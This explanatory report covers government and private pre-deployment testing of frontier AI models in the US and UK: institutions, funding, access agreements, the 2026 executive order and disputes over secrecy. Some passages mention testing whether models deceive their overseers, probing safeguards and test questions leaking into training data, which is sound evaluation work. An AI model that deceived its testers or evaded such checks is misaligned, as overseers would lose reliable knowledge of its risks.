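# Government Testing of Advanced AI Before Release: Public and Confidential Arrangements

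## What pre-deployment government testing is and how it began

In pre-deployment government testing, a state body examines a new AI model before its developer releases it, looking for abilities that could threaten national security. Testers look mainly for skill at hacking and the ability to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This report refers throughout to two government testers, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and a small center in the US Commerce Department. The US center has had three names since 2023: the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). American developers take part by agreement, as no federal law requires them to.

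### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's o1 was a frontier model when the US and UK institutes tested it in late 2024, but newer models have surpassed it in the two years since.

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, to find what harm it can do or what harm a user can get it to do. For example, a tester might pose as a programmer doing ordinary work and slip in a request for code that steals passwords. President Biden's executive order on AI defines the term more loosely, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (quoted by the law firm Covington, 2023). That definition would cover nearly every test described here, so readers learn very little from a developer's statement that a model "underwent red-teaming" unless the developer also says what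 the testers tried and on which version of the model.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best, whether or not it would normally refuse. For example, testers might give it hacking tools and a practice network, then count the machines it breaks into. A safeguard test measures how well the developer's safeguards, which are refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks, prevent misuse. Testers typically try to get the version meant for the public to give instructions it should withhold.

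The two kinds of test need different versions of the model. If a tester asks the public version how to make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily and it refuses, the tester learns something about the refusal training but nothing about what the model knows. That knowledge matters because somebody may later find a wording that gets past the refusal. A tester who had only the public version and reports that it gave no dangerous answers has therefore run a safeguard test, even if the report's title suggests otherwise. To let testers find out what the model knows, developers supply a reduced-safeguard model, a version with refusals and filters weakened or removed, which will attempt the pathogen question so that an expert can judge the answer. Developers in the United States frequently do this, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026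 notice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that houses the center.

Pre-deployment testing takes place before the public can use a model, though the results may be published after release. The US and UK institutes, for example, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and published their report in November. A developer's own staff may use a model for months before outsiders see it, and some outside organisations, known as trusted partners, may get it before the public does, usually to repair their own systems. A claim that a government tested a model "before release" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of these releases it means.

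### Two meanings of "private"

Arguments about whether testing should be public or private often confuse who does the testing with who sees the results. The tester can be a government body or a private evaluator, meaning a company or non-profit outside both government and the developer. The results can be published or shared only with the parties named in an agreement. All four combinations of these options exist.

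Governments can publish their pre-deployment tests or keep them confidential. NIST lists joint US-UK pre-deployment tests among CAISI's published work. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not yet released. Among private testers, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and published its report. In 2023, Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, tested whether Anthropic's Claude could help with biological weapons. Anthropic published an overview but withheld the detailed findings.

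| | Results published | Results confidential |
|---|---|---|
| **Government tester** | US and UK institutes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | CAISI on models still unreleased in May 2026 |
| **Private evaluator** | METR on GPT-5, 2025 | Gryphon Scientific on Claude, 2023 |

The columns separate the cases less clearly than the rows do. Gryphon's work is in the right-hand column because outsiders cannot check the findings, though they can read that the work took place and roughly what it found. Confidentiality also varies. The developer may see everything while the public sees nothing, or the testing may be classified, meaning that secrecy law covers the results and even the developer's staff may see only part of them. A tester can also change columns. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the US center had stopped publishing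 its research.

### Why governments test, and why before release

The best argument for a government tester is that some of the necessary knowledge exists only inside government. If a model gives a plausible answer about the design of a nuclear weapon, the developer needs to know whether it is right. Much of the information needed to check it is classified, so the company's own engineers can neither write a proper test nor grade the answers. A physicist with a security clearance at a weapons laboratory can do both. In hacking, the scarce knowledge is what hostile states and criminals can already do and which important systems are vulnerable to them. Without it, a tester can report that a model found a flaw but has trouble judging how much that adds to attackers' existing capabilities.

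The US center has tried to draw on this knowledge through a standing group of agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the group, called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), in November 2024. Its first members included the Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects classified networks; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. The list shows which agencies have expertise, but it is weaker evidence of how much of that expertise reaches any particular test, since agencies lend staff who have other jobs.

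Another reason is that developers have an interest in the outcome. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to sell it, and a finding of danger brings expense and delay. Hiring an outside evaluator only partly solves this if the company picks the evaluator, pays it and can go elsewhere next time. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims for AI systems still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, given CAISI's 40-odd evaluations, but most of those never became public, so the claim is closer to the truth about what an outsider could check in autumn 2026.

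Governments also have interests of their own. The Commerce Department asks its center to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and to serve as industry's main point of contact in Washington, while also looking for faults in industry's products. The Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently begun to report informally to a White House office, and that critics feared for the independence of its findings. What governments know is therefore a stronger reason for them to test AI than their neutrality. The center is also limited by its budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

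Officials also want the results for their own purposes. NIST's May 2026 notice mentions product improvements, but it also lists the aim of giving the government a clear understanding of what AI can do and where the international competition stands. A test can be worth running for that reason even if nobody intends to delay a release.

The case for testing before release, rather than afterwards when testing would be easier and less rushed, is strongest for models whose weights the developer publishes. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, remove its refusals and pass it on. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, no developer or government can get them back. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation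 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists a CAISI assessment completed after that date. An assessment at that stage can still warn buyers and help defenders prepare.

The argument for testing before release is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's own servers. The company can tighten the filters, close accounts or withdraw the model, so a mistake at release is partly reversible. But it cannot undo what users did in the meantime, including saving instructions the model gave them, and if someone steals the weights, the company is in the same position as a developer who published them. A model that is good at finding flaws in common software helps both attackers and defenders, and early testing also gives the people who maintain hospitals, banks and power grids a chance to repair those flaws first. This consideration has shaped recent American policy more than any other.

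### From Bletchley Park to CAISSI

The institutions date from one week in the autumn of 2023. On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), which required developers of powerful models to red-team them and report to the federal government. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the order also gave the Energy Department 270 days to carry out a plan for tools and facilities to evaluate models. Two days later, the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States used the summit to announce its AI Safety Institute, according to *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page from the EA Crux Project. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the American testing process as a deliberate counterpart to the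 safety institutes in Europe.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute had no power to demand models for testing. On 29 August 2024 it signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind. These memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they also did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover every frontier company.

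President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. This ended the reporting duty, but the informal agreements survived because they rested on the two companies' consent. Both agreements were still in force, in updated form, more than a year later.

On 3 June 2025 the new administration's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security. Testing remained one of the institute's tasks, but with a narrower focus on what the department called demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. According to Axios' *U.S.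 ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, observers had expected the center to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but it continued to evaluate models.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of participating developers to five. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which opened a second route into government testing alongside CAISI's agreements. The NSA leads this route, which covers only hacking. After classified tests, the NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then offer the government early access to the models that qualify.

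The center's latest name comes from an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of a new era. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the new term covers exactly what American law already defines as AI. By 12 October, Reuters was calling the center CAISSI in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The tasks on the center's web page match those of June 2025 nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the new name is not a sign that the center now tests only more advanced systems.

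### The 2026 order is voluntary

Under Executive Order 14409, companies may choose whether to submit their models. Section 3(b) directs officials to design a "voluntary framework", and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service and most of the press also read the order this way, though some accounts leave the impression that submission is mandatory.

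The confusion about whether testing is mandatory began in early May 2026, when reporters wrote that the White House was considering preclearance of new models. An early draft of the order did go further than the final text. The Next Web describes that draft as proposing 90 days of mandatory testing. The privacy and data security publication CPO Magazine reports that the president dropped this plan in mid-May after technology executives lobbied against it, but then calls it "a similar requirement", as if the signed order also contained one. By 22 May Politico had published a leaked draft, which *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes as nearly identical to the order Trump signed. Articles that mention compulsory tests or a 90-day review are therefore describing a text that never took effect. Biden's order may also have contributed to the error, because it did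 impose duties on developers, as the law firm Linklaters notes in its comparison of the two orders.

A developer that declines to take part in the 2026 framework does not violate the order, but the Congressional Research Service warns that refusals by major developers could leave the government with incomplete information.

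## Choosing the tester: government bodies, private evaluators or both

Neither American nor British law requires developers to hand over unreleased models, so a tester must be acceptable to developers as well as able to do the work. The candidates differ in expertise, speed and budget, but most problems have come from what secret information they hold and who pays them. Government bodies have the best information about weapons and foreign hackers, but governments have their own interests in the results. Private evaluators are further removed from those interests, but they depend on developers for access and, in several cases, for income.

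### What each tester knows and who pays it

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and is funded by taxpayers. It turns to other parts of government for secret information. Narayan (2026), a technology minister, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute works with the national security community and government experts, but gave no details. The institute has a conflict of interest because DSIT pays for the tests while also trying to attract the industry whose products are tested. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 sets the goal of making Britain one of the world's top three places to build and scale a technology business.

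CAISI has a similar conflict because it is industry's main point of contact in Washington. It can borrow experts from the agencies in the TRAINS group. Its closeness to the White House raises a separate problem, discussed below.

The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other candidate, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. These two activities can conflict. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the agency's defenders will want it repaired, while its intelligence collectors may prefer to leave it open. The NSA also cannot help with risks other than hacking, which is the only one Executive Order 14409 gives it to assess.

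The Energy Department's nuclear laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, employ the people who can tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct. Congress funds the laboratories through the department, and contractors run them. Their conflict of interest is milder, though a laboratory may end up judging one of its own suppliers. Los Alamos, for example, has run OpenAI's models on one of its supercomputers.

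Private evaluators mostly work from public knowledge and their own research, and their funding varies. METR relies on donations and does not charge developers for evaluations, though it depends on them for free access to their models. SecureBio, a non-profit that writes tests of practical virology, relies mainly on grants. Apollo Research, a London group that looks for signs that models are deceiving their overseers, works with developers as partners and clients. Irregular, a security company that simulates cyberattacks, has venture investors and sells its services to the leading developers. Gray Swan, a company that came out of Carnegie Mellon University, runs red-teaming contests and sells protective software.

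Evaluators that depend on developers' fees have a reason to understate risks, but other private evaluators have a reason to overstate them. A company that sells safeguards gains when tests show that existing ones are weak, and many donors to non-profit evaluators give because they already believe that AI is dangerous. Readers of a private evaluator's report should therefore ask who paid for the test, what else the evaluator sells, and to whom.

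| Tester | Who pays | Special knowledge | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | British taxpayers | Broad testing experience; help from security agencies | Its ministry courts technology companies |
| CAISSI | US taxpayers | Links to more than ten agencies | Serves industry and works closely with the White House |
| NSA | US defence and intelligence budgets | Foreign hacking, secret networks | Uses software flaws for spying |
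| Energy Department laboratories | US taxpayers | Nuclear weapon design | May use the developers' products |
| METR | Donors | What models can do on their own | Needs developers' permission |
| SecureBio | Mainly donors | Practical virology | Donors already worried about the risk |
| Apollo Research | Donors and clients | Deception by models | Developers are also clients |
| Irregular and Gray Swan | Investors and customers | Attacks on networks and safeguards | Want repeat business |

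Private evaluators can usually start soonest, since they don't need a vote in Congress, and they don't need security clearances for work on public knowledge. Governments are slow mainly when they have to build something new. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo calling for a much larger CAISI, proposed starting construction of a highly secure computing facility only after a year or more of preparation. It suggested borrowing classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories in the meantime. A government that needs to start testing quickly will probably do better to use institutions that already have cleared staff and secure facilities than to found a new one.

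### What a small budget does to the findings

DSIT has set aside £240 million for UK AISI over the four years from 2026–27, an average of £60 million (roughly $80 million) a year. CAISI has $10 million a year. A 2025 Federation of American Scientists memo estimated that a US center able to handle the most serious risks would need $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The memo was written to argue for a bigger center, so its estimates may be somewhat high. But UK AISI's budget falls within the annual range, and CAISI's is about a seventh of the minimum.

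A shortage of money also biases the results. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If a tester stops a hacking attempt after spending $100 on computing, it records a failure, but an attacker willing to spend $10,000 might succeed with the same model. Because this error only makes models look safer, a poorly funded tester's finding of danger deserves more trust than its finding of safety. The institute benefits from the argument that good tests are expensive, but the reasoning holds regardless.

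Pay is the other constraint. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* points out that AI researchers in industry can earn at least five times the federal pay cap. Some also hold shares in the companies they would be testing, which complicates hiring them. Still, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with drawing leading technical staff into government at salaries below the private sector's. CAISI offers recruits less certainty because its leadership keeps changing.

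### CAISSI and the White House

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a director for the center and fired him within days, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST, the center's parent institute, has also served as the center's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was recent and informal. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there.

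An earlier report described a more formal arrangement, in which the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Reuters relayed the report, by the technology news site The Information, on 12 October. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would be around the time its first director joined and left.

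Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The halt in the center's reports on how safely particular systems performed, which members of Congress were questioning by August, adds to this worry. However, the Associated Press account contains no example of an altered finding, and the reports had stopped before news of the planned move came out. The co-management invitation did come earlier, so White House influence could explain the halt, but so could the loss of staff and leadership.

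The more favourable reading is that the center gains influence, and perhaps money. CAISI cannot block a release, so its findings matter only if someone with power acts on them. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for bringing the center's leaders closer to where decisions on AI are made. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. This suggests that at least one developer values the center's work, but support from a company whose models the center tests is weak evidence that the testing is strict.

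Both readings may be right, since a center that gains the president's attention can also lose the freedom to tell him unwelcome things. The safeguard would be a rule that technical staff record and sign their findings before any political official sees them, with a copy going to a congressional committee that can read secret material. No one has announced such a rule for CAISSI, so its published reassurances about a model deserve some caution, especially if the White House wants that model on the market.

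UK AISI also sits inside a ministry, so it may have the same problem. Parliament has had trouble reaching it. The Business and Trade Committee complained to the institute's director that it had requested a meeting in July, waited almost two months for a reply, and was then offered a date when members would be away.

### The dispute over which government tests first

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the National Cyber Director's office, which now helps run CAISSI, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

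A senior US official defended the request to Politico by saying that "they're American companies" and that the White House had followed this policy with every new frontier model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a serious reason when a model is good at finding software flaws, because the model or its findings could leak from any additional organisation given access. The claim about existing policy is harder to assess, because UK AISI had typically tested models before their public release, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be true if US agencies had always tested first and finished early enough for UK AISI to test before release.

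The request affected several models. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. Kelly also lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September, two days before the story broke. A British test could no longer inform the decision to release models that were already on sale.

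When one ally waits for another to finish testing, the most obvious loss is time. If the US review ends the day before release, the British testers have one day. A fixed limit, such as two weeks of American testing followed by two weeks of British testing, would take much less time from the British testers than an open-ended wait, but no such limit appears in the accounts of the request.

Making Britain wait for the American tests also means losing a second opinion. Two teams with different tools tend to find different faults, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-release tests. The wait matters more because the American institute has a much smaller budget than the British one. The NSA's resources may make up for this in tests for hacking, but its tests do not cover biological and chemical weapons. In those areas, the American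 institute gets the first look, and possibly the only one before release.

Britain's defenders also lose, because hospitals and banks in London run much of the same software as those in New York and need warning of its flaws just as early. This matters to the United States too, because an attacker who breaks into a British supplier may be able to reach the supplier's American customers.

The United States has since dropped the request. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, and The Straits Times carried a Reuters story about the report the next day, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet responded to Reuters' questions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri confirmed in November that UK AISI had regained access, and put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. Anthropic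 had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the Politico story appeared, so the wait for that model was presumably longer.

The reversal allows American developers to share models with Britain but does not require them to. UK AISI still needs the developers' goodwill, and it now knows that the US government can interrupt its work with a request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should do more work that does not depend on privileged access, such as helping British testing firms become trusted providers. That would make the institute more resilient, but it would not replace what it learns from unreleased models, so a government that wants reliable early access should seek written agreements with Washington as well as with the companies.

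### Federally funded research centers as a check on the NSA

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the classified threshold for hacking ability and decides which models pass it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch a mistake. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors.

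These centers are an American compromise between a government laboratory and a private contractor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), they depend on federal support, but contractors operate them under long-term relationships with their sponsoring agencies. In theory, this lets them hire scientists the civil service could not attract and still give objective advice. Liu names four candidates: a security center run by the non-profit MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

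The proposal has advantages over hiring a private evaluator. The centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials with clearances would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, a federal program in which outside assessors examine cloud-computing services before agencies authorize their use.

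The weak point is the assessors' lack of independence from the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and pays for most of their work. The Center for Communications and Computing is an even more awkward choice because the NSA itself sponsors it, so a scientist there would be checking the judgement of the center's own funder. A center with a different sponsor, such as one of the Energy Department's laboratories, would be a more convincing check, though it would know less about the NSA's methods.

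Liu accepts that an extra assessor takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. The time needed depends on what the assessor checks. Reviewing the NSA's test and threshold once, and again whenever they change, need not delay any particular model, whereas re-examining every model would delay each release. Under the order's framework, once the NSA has designated a covered model, participating developers are asked to give the government up to 30 days of access before trusted partners receive it. Two more weeks would add substantially to that, and in a voluntary scheme each addition gives developers another reason to stay out. It would probably be better to review the test itself in full and then re-check only models that score close to the threshold.

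### Independence rules for private evaluators

Private evaluators have begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, including the evaluator's independence, its access to the model and openness about its methods. A common minimum makes it harder for a developer to find an evaluator who will accept less.

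*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, in which auditors would use deep access to unpublished company information to examine a company's safety and security practices as well as its models. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would help readers of test reports, because "independently tested" can currently mean a few days of testing through a chat window or months of work inside the company.

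Neither scheme can yet deal with the developer's power to choose its evaluator. Credit-rating agencies had professional standards before the 2008 financial crisis but faced the same problem, because the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could switch to a more generous agency. Licensing evaluators would at least let governments punish bad work, but a licensed evaluator that depends on one or two big clients would still have reason to please them.

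Who assigns the work therefore probably matters more than who pays for it. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a government body could then choose the evaluator for each model, so that an evaluator would not risk its next job by writing a harsh report. Where the developer chooses the evaluator, the contract should fix the fee in advance, whatever the result, and let the evaluator publicly correct the developer if the developer misdescribes the findings. The evaluator should also disclose its other business with the developer and any shares its staff hold in the company. If a developer refuses these terms, readers have reason to trust the report less.

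### Matching the tester to the risk

A workable rule is to assign each test to an evaluator with the expertise to judge whether the answers are correct, and then have another evaluator, funded by a different source, check the work.

Of the possible testers, only the Energy Department's laboratories can lawfully and competently grade a model's answers about nuclear weapons, and a second weapons laboratory can check the grading. For hacking, CAISI, UK AISI or a company such as Irregular can test how a model performs against a practice network. The NSA is needed only for comparisons with foreign states' abilities and for tests involving secret systems. Much of the knowledge needed to test biological risks is in university laboratories and published papers, so SecureBio or a similar group can write and grade most of the questions, while a government tester adds what intelligence agencies know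 about actual plots.

Testing whether a model deceives its overseers or acts outside its instructions requires hardly any classified information, so METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI are all suitable testers, and there is little reason to involve an intelligence agency. The same goes for most tests of safeguards, where a variety of attackers matters more than security clearances. Gray Swan's contests are useful for these tests.

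A smaller country without weapons laboratories or an NSA could still test for most of these risks with a modest team, a contract with one or two private evaluators, and Inspect, the evaluation software that UK AISI provides for free. Several other national institutes and private evaluators already use Inspect. The country would have to rely on an ally for nuclear questions, and should get the ally's written promise to help before it needs an answer.

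## Agreeing on access, time and confidentiality

A tester can examine only what the developer provides, for as long as the developer allows, so what a test can show depends heavily on the terms the two sides agree. A skilled team with four days and a model that refuses every dangerous question may learn less than an average team with a month and a version with reduced safeguards. Readers of a test report should therefore check the terms of access before the scores.

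### What the agreement must settle

Which version of the model is tested probably matters most. Testing an early version leaves time to fix problems, but developers keep training, and the released model may be more capable than the one tested. Testing a nearly finished version gives more accurate results but leaves less time to act on them. The agreement should therefore require the developer to report any later change to the model and to allow new tests if the change is large. It should also give testers access to both a version with reduced safeguards, to measure capability, and the public version with its filters, to test the safeguards.

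An agreement that gives testers two weeks with a model should state when the two weeks begin. If they begin when the developer sends a password, and the testers' tools then don't work with the model for three days, the testers lose about a fifth of their time. Usage limits that suit an ordinary customer can halt a hacking test that needs thousands of attempts. Testers also need an engineer at the company who can explain a strange error within hours.

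The two sides must also list who will see the findings (the developer, other agencies, allied governments, legislators, the public) and decide who may change the report. A developer has good reason to ask testers to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but it also has a commercial reason to want findings softened, for example from "serious" to "moderate". A fair clause would give the developer a few days to object to specific passages, leave the final decision to the tester, and let the tester disclose that it removed something.

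The developer mainly worries that its model's weights will be stolen. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation of proprietary AI, notes that companies may need to keep weights even from some of their own staff. The tester worries that its questions will leak into the developer's training data, because the next model could then learn to refuse those exact questions while still answering similar ones, making the test useless.

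### The two American texts

The United States has two sets of terms for testing AI models before release. CAISI has agreements with five developers, the latest from May 2026, and section 3(b) of Executive Order 14409 outlines terms for models that cross the NSA's hacking threshold. The table compares the order's text with NIST's summary of the agreements. The agreements themselves may contain further terms.

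| Term | CAISI agreements, as NIST describes them | Section 3(b) of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | Not specified |
| Timing | Before and after public release | Before release to "other trusted partners" |
| Length of access | Not stated | Up to 30 days |
| Computing and staff help | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who takes part | Evaluators from across government | "The Federal Government" |
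| Who may edit reports | Not stated | Not stated |
| Protection of secrets | Allows testing in classified settings | Confidentiality, security and intellectual-property rules, details left open |

The agreements are stronger on access. Testing in classified settings lets a weapons scientist put secret questions to a model without exposing them on an ordinary network. Testing after release lets the center retest a model when the developer updates it or when somebody finds a new way past its safeguards. But NIST writes only that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards, which may not mean they are required to. It also describes the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with fast progress. That flexibility is useful to testers, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell what minimum access the center can insist on.

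The order is more specific about time, but many accounts misreport what it offers. Under the text in the Federal Register, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Public release may come much later. Suppose a developer plans to give its model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. A full 30-day period would begin on 30 January. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the period as running up to public release, which would move the start to 2 March, after the partners already had the model.

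Giving the government access first lets it find out how dangerous a model is before it helps choose who gets the model next, a role it is also offered under section 3(b). But a full government review makes the trusted partners wait a month, and they may be hospitals or power companies that need the model to find flaws in their own systems. The order does not require the government's access to end when the partners' access begins, so a good agreement would let testing continue until public release.

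The length of the window was negotiated. According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, the draft that the president rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. BGR describes the 90-day window as voluntary, but some press accounts called it mandatory. BGR managing director Sean Cooksey considered the cut to 30 days a minor win for the technology industry because the rest of the order barely changed.

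Section 3(b) lists the kinds of protection a developer should receive, including safeguards against insiders and limits on how the government may use the model, but defines none of them. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned developers that the review window posed intellectual-property and competitive risks, and advised them to check the terms closely before opting in. One such risk is that a trusted partner could also be a rival. The firm added that foreign developers might face objections at home to giving a model to an American intelligence agency.

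### A framework that only invited companies have read

The order gave officials 60 days to turn this outline into a working framework. A White House official said they finished by the deadline of 1 August 2026, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the administration would not reveal the framework's contents. On 4 August, officials explained it to invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and told them it would remain unpublished.

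Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They described a scheme for closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither of which was clearly defined. Officials from several agencies would review the models, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used them. The government encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the tested version less likely to change before release, but leaves developers little time to fix any problems the testers find.

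Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a large concession, because companies use their unreleased models internally, and it would cover a use that many earlier oversight proposals left out. But the order requires protection against insiders when the government has access, so the phrase could refer to government employees. The difference matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to take part, but it can't be resolved without the text.

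The largest developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, helped shape the terms by commenting together on a draft, according to a Politico report summarised in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. In A/B testing, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups, often real customers, and compares the results. If the exemption covers tests on customers, some could be using a version of a model before the government has finished reviewing it.

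#### The exclusion of open models

The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. Yet the case for testing these models before release seems stronger, since developers cannot recall published weights. Nolan points out that the most capable open models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and have worried officials in Washington more than any others.

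The exclusion is easier to defend on practical grounds. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the scheme was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models. It relies on companies that want to be on good terms with the US government, and Chinese developers have no such incentive. Early access for selected partners also gives less protection if anyone can download the model a few weeks later.

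That defence does not cover American developers of open models, who might well volunteer. Some are unsure whether they could submit a model, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Such a developer could ask the Commerce Department's testing center for an agreement like those of May 2026, since NIST's description of those agreements does not limit them to closed models.

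#### The complaint about secrecy

A company that was not at the briefing would be agreeing to testing without knowing how the government would store its model, which officials would see it or what would happen to the results. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that such firms would stay out of the reviews for this reason. Because the reviews are voluntary, secrecy could reduce participation.

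Although the order lets any developer ask whether its model qualifies, exclusion hurts a company whose next model might, because it has to plan its release date, secure computers and customer contracts months ahead. Larger rivals have a further advantage if the framework resembles the reviews some of them have already been through, as Semafor expected in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House might answer that the excluded firms lose little because many of them make models that are unlikely to qualify. Forlini also reported that some smaller companies attended the briefing, although Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

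The government has never given a proper reason for withholding the text. It came closest when a White House official told Axios that the government would not necessarily share an unclassified document with everyone. This suggests that the framework is unclassified, and nothing in the order requires officials to keep it secret. Semafor asked the White House for its reasons and got no response. Yet officials had told companies at the briefing that they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

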